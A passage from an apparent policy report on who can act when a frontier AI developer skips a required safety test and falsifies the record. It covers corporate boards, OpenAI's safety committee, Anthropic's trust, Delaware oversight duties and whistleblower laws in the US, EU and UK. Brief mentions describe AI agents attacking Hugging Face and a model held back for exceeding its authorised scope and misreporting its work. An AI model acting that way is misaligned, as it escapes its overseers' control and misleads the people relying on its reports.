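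For serious concerns, AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer before escalating them internally. That seems right, since the employee can still report internally afterwards and the delay matters little unless the launch is only days away. The lawyer can also tell him what evidence he may keep. OpenAI's policy lists taking company documents outside its IT systems as theft, "unless protected by law", so an employee who emails himself the false test record could give the company a reason to dismiss him. Until he gets advice, he is safer writing down which record is false, where the company stores it and when he saw it.

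## Independent boards and trusts

If a vice-president ordered the false test record, the compliance team has to investigate someone who may outrank everyone on it. A board of directors can dismiss even the chief executive, but directors usually have other jobs, meet only a few times a year, and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they supervise.

### What a board needs

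Suppose the employee writes to a director about the skipped test. He needs an inbox that executives can't read, or the vice-president may see the letter first. The director needs the power to demand the computing logs, since an executive's summary could repeat the false record. She may not be able to interpret the logs, so she also needs an engineer and a lawyer whom the board chooses and pays. If they find no test and the launch is two days away, the board needs the authority to stop it. The chief executive must not be able to remove her for using that authority.

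A board that has only some of these things can easily fail. A director with the power to halt launches can't use it if she hears about the missing test a month after the launch. Even if she sees the logs in time, she may let the matter go if she owes her seat to the chief executive. OpenAI's directors used their power to dismiss the chief executive in 2023, but they had struggled to get reliable information about what he was doing.

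### OpenAI's 2023 board dispute

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Almost the whole staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Of the four directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever left the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed.

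Toner gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

Altman has a reasonable answer to the complaint about ChatGPT, since OpenAI's staff had thought of it as a modest research preview built on an existing type of model. OpenAI said that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it. Inaccurate statements about safety processes would be more serious, because directors can't supervise a process they have been misinformed about. Such statements are also easier to check, because an approval normally leaves a record.

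Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who wrote the Altman biography *The Optimist* (2025), described two such statements about the joint safety board with Microsoft. In late 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. The next year, Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need the safety board's approval. Murati asked OpenAI's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, who contradicted Altman's account.

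Toner and Murati both checked in the right way, by going to a source that didn't depend on Altman. Neither check required an investigation. But Murati was an executive, and the directors learned of her doubts only because she and Sutskever chose to share them.

Sworn testimony, including Murati's in 2026 about the legal team, has since supported part of this account. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he wrote a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors, and that most of its screenshots came from Murati. He also acknowledged relying on second-hand information that he hadn't checked with everyone concerned. The memo, Murati's testimony and some of the press accounts may therefore all depend on one witness, Murati. Kwon's answer is better corroboration, because he was in a position to know what the lawyers had advised. But it doesn't establish whether Altman lied or misunderstood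 a lawyer.

Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after the dispute, rejected Toner's criticisms. He pointed out that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return, and cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

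Taylor's argument about the staff shows that Altman was popular, and perhaps that employees feared a planned sale of their shares would fall through. It has no bearing on whether he told directors the truth. The law firm's findings are stronger evidence, and the criticism of the directors' haste seems fair. But the published findings explain why the directors acted, not whether Altman's statements about the safety board were accurate. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't tell how the lawyers assessed Kwon's answer.

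### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. That September, after the committee completed a 90-day review, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the group would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee, which could previously only make recommendations, would now supervise safety evaluations and be able to delay launches. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. In November 2025 the committee still had four members, including Kolter and Nakasone.

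The committee's powers became harder to remove in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the change, but they agreed not to object after OpenAI gave them written undertakings.

Under those undertakings, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the for-profit company's directors. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions, the for-profit company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

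Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the for-profit company's. According to Fortune (2025), he can observe all of the company board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. He said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

If Kolter learned about the skipped test in time, he and his colleagues could clearly stop the launch, and they could also get the records. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the committee demand reports and information from the company's leaders, and lets the board reverse the leaders' decisions. The right to see what the other board receives would help much less, because that board could be reading the same false record, so the committee would have to ask for the logs.

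It is less clear that the employee's report would reach the committee, since OpenAI's compliance team decides which safety concerns to refer. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 wrote to the committee directly, but only after losing their jobs. OpenAI named outside experts to advise the committee in 2024, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin, but it is unclear whether the committee can hire experts without management's agreement.

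Altman can't dismiss Kolter on his own, because the Foundation's board chooses its own members and Altman had one of its eight votes at the time of the restructuring. A bigger weakness is that most of those eight also sat on the for-profit company's board. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the company's board. Two is few if the others must reconsider, as Foundation directors, a launch they already approved as company directors.

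#### What the committee did in 2026

OpenAI had several occasions to use the committee in 2026. It paused training after its agents' attack on Hugging Face and again after a later incident. Between the two pauses, it rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, which it said meant the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In late September it decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

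No public account seems to credit the committee with any of these decisions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the last one by saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

The committee may have insisted on holding the model back, agreed with a decision managers had already made, or only been told about it. OpenAI could have let Jain speak for the company in any of these cases, so her statement is hardly evidence of which one happened. Kolter had told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays, but he wouldn't say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

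Some confidentiality is reasonable, since details of a dangerous model's weaknesses could help attackers. But the committee could publish the date it reviewed each major launch, and whether it asked for changes, without revealing anything about the model. At present, if a committee has never used its power, outsiders can't tell whether it saw no need to or didn't dare.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

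At Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors. The company describes the Trust as an independent group of five trustees insulated from any financial interest in Anthropic. In July 2026 the Trust had four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs it; Richard Fontaine; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar; and Ben Bernanke, former head of the US Federal Reserve. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reported that Anthropic planned to add a fifth later.

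The trustees can advise Anthropic's leaders, but their formal power is over the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a special class of stock, Class T, through which the Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. The trustees therefore can't directly stop a launch. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, either. They would have to persuade the directors to act, or replace them and wait for the new directors to do so.

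#### Whether the Trust controls the board

Shortly before the share offering, the Trust had not filled all the seats that would give it a majority on Anthropic's board. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats in early October, four of them for the Trust to fill. The Trust had appointed Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was empty. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected, held the other three seats. As chief executive, Dario Amodei broke ties.

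If the three directors the Trust had chosen had wanted to delay a launch because of the skipped test, and the other three had wanted to go ahead, Amodei would have cast the deciding vote on his own company's launch. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the empty seat.

Anthropic changed the structure for the offering. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared seven drafts of the filing and found that the Trust held control in the first. A later draft added a single share for the seven co-founders that carries 50.1% of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. According to Legal 500, if the founders can't agree, the share's votes are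 split in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes.

The Trust's majority also depends on one director. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a repost of a news report, describes three directors elected by the Trust, three elected by shareholders, and a seventh nominated by the Trust. The board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove the seventh, and the founders are expected to control that committee. If this is right, the Trust can replace only three directors on its own, one short of a majority. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) adds that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Stock-exchange rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because of the Trust's power over the board.

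Anthropic also set up the Trust so that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend its terms without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls this a "failsafe" for shareholders and says the required majority would grow over time. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check the current threshold. After a close reading of Anthropic's new filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

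He also thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The membership partly supports this. Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, two early trustees with backgrounds in AI safety and policy, left in its first year or so, and the four named in 2026 are better known for work in health, foreign policy, law and economics. Expertise in AI safety matters more in a dispute about whether a test was hard enough than in a case of a false test record, which an experienced judge or central banker could recognise as serious. In either case the trustees would need technical advisers, and it isn't public whether they can hire their own.

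#### What the Trust did in 2026

The Trust's best-documented power is choosing directors, and it chose three of those on Anthropic's board in October 2026. Two of them, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. The trustees also wrote a closing commentary for Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

There is no clear public evidence that the Trust stopped or delayed anything. The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force until February 2026 required the board to consult the Trust before changing the policy. The trustees should therefore have had a say when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but their advice doesn't seem to be public. Outsiders would have wanted to know if the board had gone ahead despite the trustees' objections.

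| What a board needs | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| A route around management | None guaranteed; compliance decides what to refer | None published; some reports can go to a director |
| Power to demand records | Yes, from the company's leaders | Depends on an unpublished agreement |
| Its own advisers | OpenAI named some in 2024; the right to hire others is unclear | Unclear |
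| Authority to stop a launch | Yes | No; it can only influence or replace directors |
| Members whom management cannot remove | Largely; the Foundation's board chooses them | Largely; trustees choose successors after consulting Anthropic |

OpenAI's committee is better placed to handle the skipped test, because it could order a delay the same day. The Trust is better suited to a longer-running problem, such as a board that keeps ignoring falsified records, because it can change who sits on the board. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* names both as bodies to which outside evaluators could take unresolved concerns. For this to work at Anthropic, the trustees would need an agreed way to pass an urgent concern to directors who can act on it.

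### What Delaware law requires of directors

Directors also have a legal reason to ask for bad news. Since the 1996 *Caremark* case, Delaware courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for alerting them to important risks, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. The judge in that case called a claim that directors breached these duties "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win. Two later cases show what such a claim requires.

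In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. Blue Bell had recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workforce. The shareholder obtained the board's minutes and used them to argue that the board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the minutes didn't show that any had reached the directors.

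The lower court dismissed the case, and Delaware's Supreme Court revived it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food-safety rules, had manuals for its staff and received government inspections. The Supreme Court said none of this showed that the board itself had tried to monitor safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

The Boeing case followed two crashes of the company's 737 MAX aircraft, which killed 346 people. Shareholders argued that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board didn't discuss it regularly. Managers weren't required to report on it, and employees had no system for bringing safety complaints to the directors. According to the complaint, the board treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed the claim against the directors to proceed. They settled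 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to changes including an ombudsman for staff concerns.

Both courts were deciding only whether the cases could continue, so they had to assume that the shareholders' well-pleaded allegations were true. Neither court ruled that the directors had broken their duty. Still, the rulings give directors a strong incentive to put safety on the agenda and keep minutes.

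#### How far this applies to AI companies

The duty covers the directors of Anthropic and of OpenAI's for-profit company, because both companies are Delaware corporations. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance more interests than usual, but they must still monitor the company's main risks. A court would probably see the safety of frontier models as central to a company that sells little else. That argument would be harder to make about Google's parent, Alphabet, where AI is one large business among several.

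No Delaware court seems to have decided such a case about a frontier developer. The rulings have helped shareholders most where a company broke the law, and courts have been much less willing to blame directors for a business risk that turned out badly. Before California's SB 53 took effect, a developer that ignored its own voluntary framework could have called that a business decision. Now ignoring the framework may also break the law, which strengthens a claim against the directors.

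The duty applies less clearly to the unusual bodies above these companies. Anthropic's trustees are not its directors, so their duties depend mainly on the trust agreement and the law of trusts. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with no shareholders to sue its directors, so enforcement is left largely to the attorneys general. The companies beneath these bodies do have shareholders, and Anthropic's share offering could help enforcement there a little by letting many more people ask for the board's minutes and sue on the company's behalf.

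In the skipped-test example, the directors would probably win if the board had a safety committee that met every month and read a false report, because they had tried in good faith to monitor the risk. They would be much more likely to lose if the company had no system for informing them about safety, or if the minutes showed that they had received the employee's complaint and done nothing. Anthropic's quarterly reports to the board on internal complaints are useful evidence of a working system, but they also make it harder for a director to claim ignorance.

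### Whether boards can resist management and investors

Critics can fairly object that none of this makes a board independent in practice, because it relies on managers for information and on investors for the company's survival. The 2023 dispute supports both points. The directors needed executives to tell them what the chief executive had said. They had the legal right to dismiss him, but when they did, staff and investors objected so strongly that the decision didn't last.

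The information problem is easier to fix. Directors can choose a few launches at random and have their own adviser trace each required test to the computing job that ran it, without waiting for a complaint. They can also meet the testing team without executives present. Toner asked for proof that the safety board had approved three features and found that two approvals were missing. Her request took little effort, and a board could make the same one before every launch.

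Anthropic's financial commitments are a harder problem for its board. The company reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, in a November 2026 filing described in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. Mowshowitz puts revenue for the latest quarter at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at the same rate. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing or raising money, and a board that stopped it from releasing new models for a year would endanger both.

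Directors who refused a short delay, however, would be exaggerating if they said the company's survival was at stake. Suppose that rerunning the skipped test held up a launch by two weeks and cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue in that time, or about $260 million. Mowshowitz estimates that the company had $131 billion on hand even before the offering, so it could easily afford the loss.

Investors can also press for weaker rules long before any particular launch. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) noted that the attorneys general still require OpenAI's Foundation to focus on safety and let it veto safety decisions. But if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask them to modify the agreement. The attorneys general could refuse, which is an advantage of having made the promises to them. Anthropic added its founders'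 share during private drafting. That share protects the company from outside investors but also gives more power to people who run the company.

Boards are therefore most likely to act on a process concern when the remedy is small and comes early. Ordering a team to rerun one test doesn't require directors to decide whether the chief executive is honest, and few employees would threaten to resign over it. If the logs then showed that someone had falsified the record on an executive's orders, the directors would have the evidence before they had to decide whether to dismiss anyone.

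## Regulators and legislatures

If the board does nothing about the false test record, the employee can take it to a public authority. A regulator may be able to force a company to hand over its records, and the company's executives cannot fire the regulator's staff. But regulators can usually act only where a company may have broken a law, and many of the laws that protect people who report to regulators cover only reports of possible lawbreaking. Process concerns are often about a company breaking its own rules, which may not be illegal.

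### Concerns that involve no breach of law

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for staff at frontier developers, because most of them work in California. The section bars employers from punishing an employee for reporting a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, either to a government agency or inside the company. The employee only needs reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, so the section also covers honest mistakes.

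Until 2026 this was little help to someone reporting the skipped test, because California didn't require developers to follow their safety frameworks. They would have had to connect the test to some other law, perhaps by arguing that the company had misled its investors. The institute gives a more alarming example, in which a company releases a model even though tests show that, with a little jailbreaking, it can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If the release broke no law, section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who warned the government.

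Federal trade-secret law has a similar gap, because its exception for confidential reports to officials and lawyers covers only suspected violations of law. An employee who revealed secret test results because a model seemed dangerous, without suspecting any violation, could still be sued.

Some legislatures protect reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Illinois has a similar rule for all employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts haven't read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

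This standard fits technical findings better than process concerns. An employee who has seen a model explain how to make a weapon can describe the danger, but one who knows only that nobody tested for it can't, because the test would have shown whether the danger existed. The second employee could argue that the previous model came close to a dangerous threshold and that this one is more capable, but a company's lawyer would call that speculation. Jacob Coxon's warning that humanity will probably lose control of AI would be even less likely to meet the standard, since it isn't about one company's model or any particular failure.

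An employee can also lose protection by choosing the wrong recipient. Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations and lost his job. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, but in 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he hadn't. An older law, Sarbanes-Oxley, does protect internal reports at listed companies, but employees have only 180 days to file a retaliation complaint.

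The ruling could affect AI staff if a safety statement is also made to investors. Suppose Anthropic's share-offering documents described its testing and an employee knew the description was false. If she told only her manager and then lost her job, she couldn't sue under Dodd-Frank. California's section 1102.5 would still cover her because it also protects internal reports.

### Whether to protect reports of policy breaches

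A legislature could also protect employees who report that a company has broken its own safety policy. In a 2025 draft report on frontier AI, a group of experts appointed by California's governor discussed protecting people who report risky conduct that violates company policies but isn't illegal. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected that the draft seemed to limit protection to cases where the company had broken a policy. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI but were giving their own views.

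They argued that such a limit would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for help with biological weapons and another promises nothing. Both launch a model without the test. Because of the promise, only the first developer's staff could safely report the missing test, and that developer's lawyers might well advise it to promise less next time.

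This is a good argument against protecting only reports of policy breaches. It is weaker against protecting reports of danger as well, because staff at the second developer would then have some protection too. Even then, each specific promise would give the first developer's staff one more thing they could safely report. Bullock and Arnold recommended the danger standard, which doesn't depend on what a company has promised. But as with the skipped test, that standard can leave unprotected someone who knows that a safeguard failed and doesn't yet know whether it mattered.

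California's legislature addressed part of this problem by requiring every large developer to have a framework and follow it. Developers can still write vague frameworks, but they can't avoid commitments by having no framework, and an employee who reports a breach is now reporting a violation of law.

### What SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires only large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

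At a large developer, the skipped test could break the law in three ways:

1. The developer failed to follow its framework, if the framework required the test.
2. It made a false statement about following the framework, if it publicly claimed to have run the test.
3. Its transparency report was wrong. The law requires one by the time a new model launches, with a summary of the risk assessments and their results.

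The law excuses false statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If the people who wrote the system card had copied a false record without knowing it was false, the company might have a defence to the second violation. That exception doesn't apply to the first, so the company would still have broken the law by not running the test.

Not every broken promise violates the law. The framework covers catastrophic risk, so a promise about child safety in another document would fall outside it. The company can also change the framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. For up to a month, outsiders could therefore be comparing its conduct with a version it had already replaced. If the wording is ambiguous, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general has to persuade a court that the stricter reading is right.

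#### Which reports and which people

One of the two kinds of report that SB 53 protects is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The definition would probably still exclude a model that gave terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, an example the Institute for Law & AI used to criticize an earlier draft.

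The other kind is a report that the developer has violated the law's rules for developers. Someone who reports a breach of the developer's framework doesn't have to show that anybody would have been hurt, so this kind is far more useful for most process concerns. Sayidali and colleagues describe SB 53 as protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold, but that limit applies only to reports of danger.

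These protections and SB 53's internal channel apply only to "covered employees", whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. The California State Assembly lists removing contractors among the changes that narrowed the bill. The computer engineer who noticed the missing test job may not be covered either.

She still has some protection, however, because SB 53 preserves the rights of other employees to report violations of it under section 1102.5. Skipping a test that the framework required is now a violation of state law, so she can report it to the government or to someone at the company with authority to investigate. This also helps with trade secrets, because an employee who confidentially sends the attorney general evidence of the skipped test is now reporting a suspected violation of law. She couldn't rely on section 1102.5 to report a danger that broke no law, and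 she has no legal right to the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 creates.

Under SB 53, covered employees can make protected reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't define "federal authority", so it isn't clear whether a single member of Congress would count. Journalists, support organisations and outside evaluators are not on the list, so a researcher who told METR about a skipped test would not be making one of these protected reports, even if what he said was true.

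If the company punishes an employee for reporting, the employee can sue. The employee first has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. This burden on the company helps employees considerably in cases like OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026, where the timing was suspicious and the company gave a different reason. However, she had objected to a product launch and to child-safety risks, and SB 53 may not protect objections of that kind. An employee can also ask a court to block the punishment while the case continues, and the court must consider whether the punishment would discourage colleagues from speaking up.

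The penalty for the company is small. The legislature cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly. Anthropic, at its recent rate of about $67 billion a year, takes in $1 million of revenue roughly every eight minutes. A developer could pay several such fines more easily than delay a launch by a day. So the embarrassment of a public case would probably deter it more than the fine.

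### Europe, New York and Britain

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and assess and reduce their risks. A developer that skipped an important test could break this rule even if its own framework never mentioned the test. An employee would therefore have less need to prove exactly what the company had promised, but might have to argue about which tests the act requires.

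In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected violations. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions without learning who they are. But the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws, didn't fully extend to the AI Act until 2 August 2026, so people who used the tool before then had less protection.

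The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on the same day. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ultimately restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $67 billion in yearly revenue, 3% is about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for a single violation.

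The directive covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. It also protects someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. But it works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in San Francisco who sends the AI Office a report about a model sold in Europe may still have to rely on California law if her employer dismisses her.

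New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach. New York had less need for new whistleblower rules because its general law already covers reports of legal violations and of substantial and specific danger, and protects former employees and independent contractors. Under that law, people must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body. An exception applies if the employee reasonably believes that telling the employer would lead to the destruction of evidence, which someone reporting a false test record could well believe.

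Britain's whistleblowing law covers danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. But Britain has no general AI regulator, so it can be hard to find the right body to report to. Workers who report outside the company get the strongest protection when they go to a "prescribed" body about a matter within its area of responsibility, such as the data-protection regulator for a privacy breach. If a company skips a test of whether its model can help with cyberattacks, no prescribed body is clearly responsible. The government's AI Security Institute would understand the report, but it relies on agreements with developers for access and has no legal power to demand their records.

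### The federal bill

The US has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that three Republican and three Democratic senators joined him.

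The bill covers three kinds of report: AI-related violations of federal law, a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, and security weaknesses that could let foreign states or others steal AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's security would have fit the third kind. Employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer, and could win back their jobs with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Companies couldn't use a contract to make staff give up these rights. The bill doesn't protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

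Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the federal bill as covering former staff and independent contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. Employees would get no share of any fine. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) found that the bill already has most of what strong legislation needs, but proposed changes to its scope, penalties, remedies and reporting channels.

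The bill would fit the skipped test less well than this list suggests, because it refers to violations of federal law and the breach of the framework violates California law. The employee would have to argue instead that the company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger, which would be difficult because nobody had measured the danger. He would still have California's protection, unless Congress also took that away.

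Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were discussing a measure that would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks. If that measure covered the duty to follow a framework, skipping a test the framework requires might no longer be a violation that section 1102.5 lets employees report. Transparency International U.S. (2025) had warned about this in a letter from a coalition of whistleblower groups, which argued that the federal whistleblower bill would fulfil its potential only if there were meaningful AI laws whose violations people could report.

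Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could close the gap. It would make developers write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's authors, says it would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If it also made companies follow their plans, skipping a planned test could become a federal violation, and the whistleblower bill would directly cover a report about it. Trahan has since been rewriting her bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

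Neither bill seems close to passing. Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a procedure that any one senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate's version of the defence bill had been stuck since July, when a vote to begin debate failed. If the two bills don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them to continue.

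| Law | People it protects | Does it cover a report that nobody ran a required test? | Recipients outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if a large developer's framework required the test | Attorney general, federal authorities |
| Labor Code 1102.5 (California) | Employees generally | Yes, because SB 53 makes the breach illegal | Government agencies |
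| Whistleblowing Directive and AI Act (EU) | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Probably, if the AI Act required the test | AI Office, national authorities; the public in some cases |
| General whistleblower law (New York) | Employees, former employees, independent contractors | Probably from 2027, under the RAISE Act | Public bodies, usually after telling the employer |
| Whistleblowing law (UK) | Workers | Perhaps, as a danger to health or safety | Prescribed bodies, none of them specific to AI |
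| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Employees, former employees, contractors | Only if it amounts to ignoring a substantial and specific danger, or breaks a federal law | Congress, Justice Department |

### What happens after a regulator receives a report

The employee could call the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which SB 53 lets covered employees use. The person who answers probably won't know what a safety framework is, so a good report would name the developer, the launch date, the sentence in the framework that required the test, and the record that falsely shows the test as done. It would also mention any upcoming launch, because otherwise it may wait behind hundreds of complaints about unpaid wages and fraud.

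The attorney general's office then has to decide whether the case falls under its authority. A breach of the framework does, since only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The state's Office of Emergency Services also receives reports about frontier models, but its channel is for critical safety incidents, such as a catastrophic harm or a loss of control that injures someone, and failing to run a test doesn't qualify.

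The employee's name needs protection from the start. The law on the hotline requires officials to keep a caller's identity and employer confidential during their initial review, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. But the attorney general may pass such a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but that list doesn't include the employee's confidentiality. The employee would be wise to leave anything only he could know out of his written report and explain it in an interview instead.

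The office can subpoena the computing logs under its general subpoena power, which SB 53 doesn't expand. Its first letter should tell the company to preserve its records. The letter should also ask for records of several launches, as an embedded evaluator would, so that the request doesn't identify the employee. The company can go to court to narrow the demand, which may take months.

The investigator then conducts interviews. She has an advantage over the company's compliance team because she can question the vice-president under oath and he can't affect her pay. But she needs someone with her who can tell whether "we reused the earlier results" is a reasonable explanation. The attorney general could hire an expert or ask the federal government's AI testers for help.

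If the evidence supports the report, the office can sue or negotiate a settlement. SB 53 provides for a fine but doesn't give the attorney general explicit power to stop a launch or order a company to run the test. A settlement could include both, and might be more useful than the fine. For example, a company that wanted to avoid a public trial might agree to let an outsider check its test records for three years.

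SB 53 requires a company to update an employee every month about a report he makes through its internal channel, but it doesn't require the state to send updates or meet any deadline. An employee who reports to the state could wait a year without knowing whether anyone had looked at his report. The EU's directive is better here because it requires national authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

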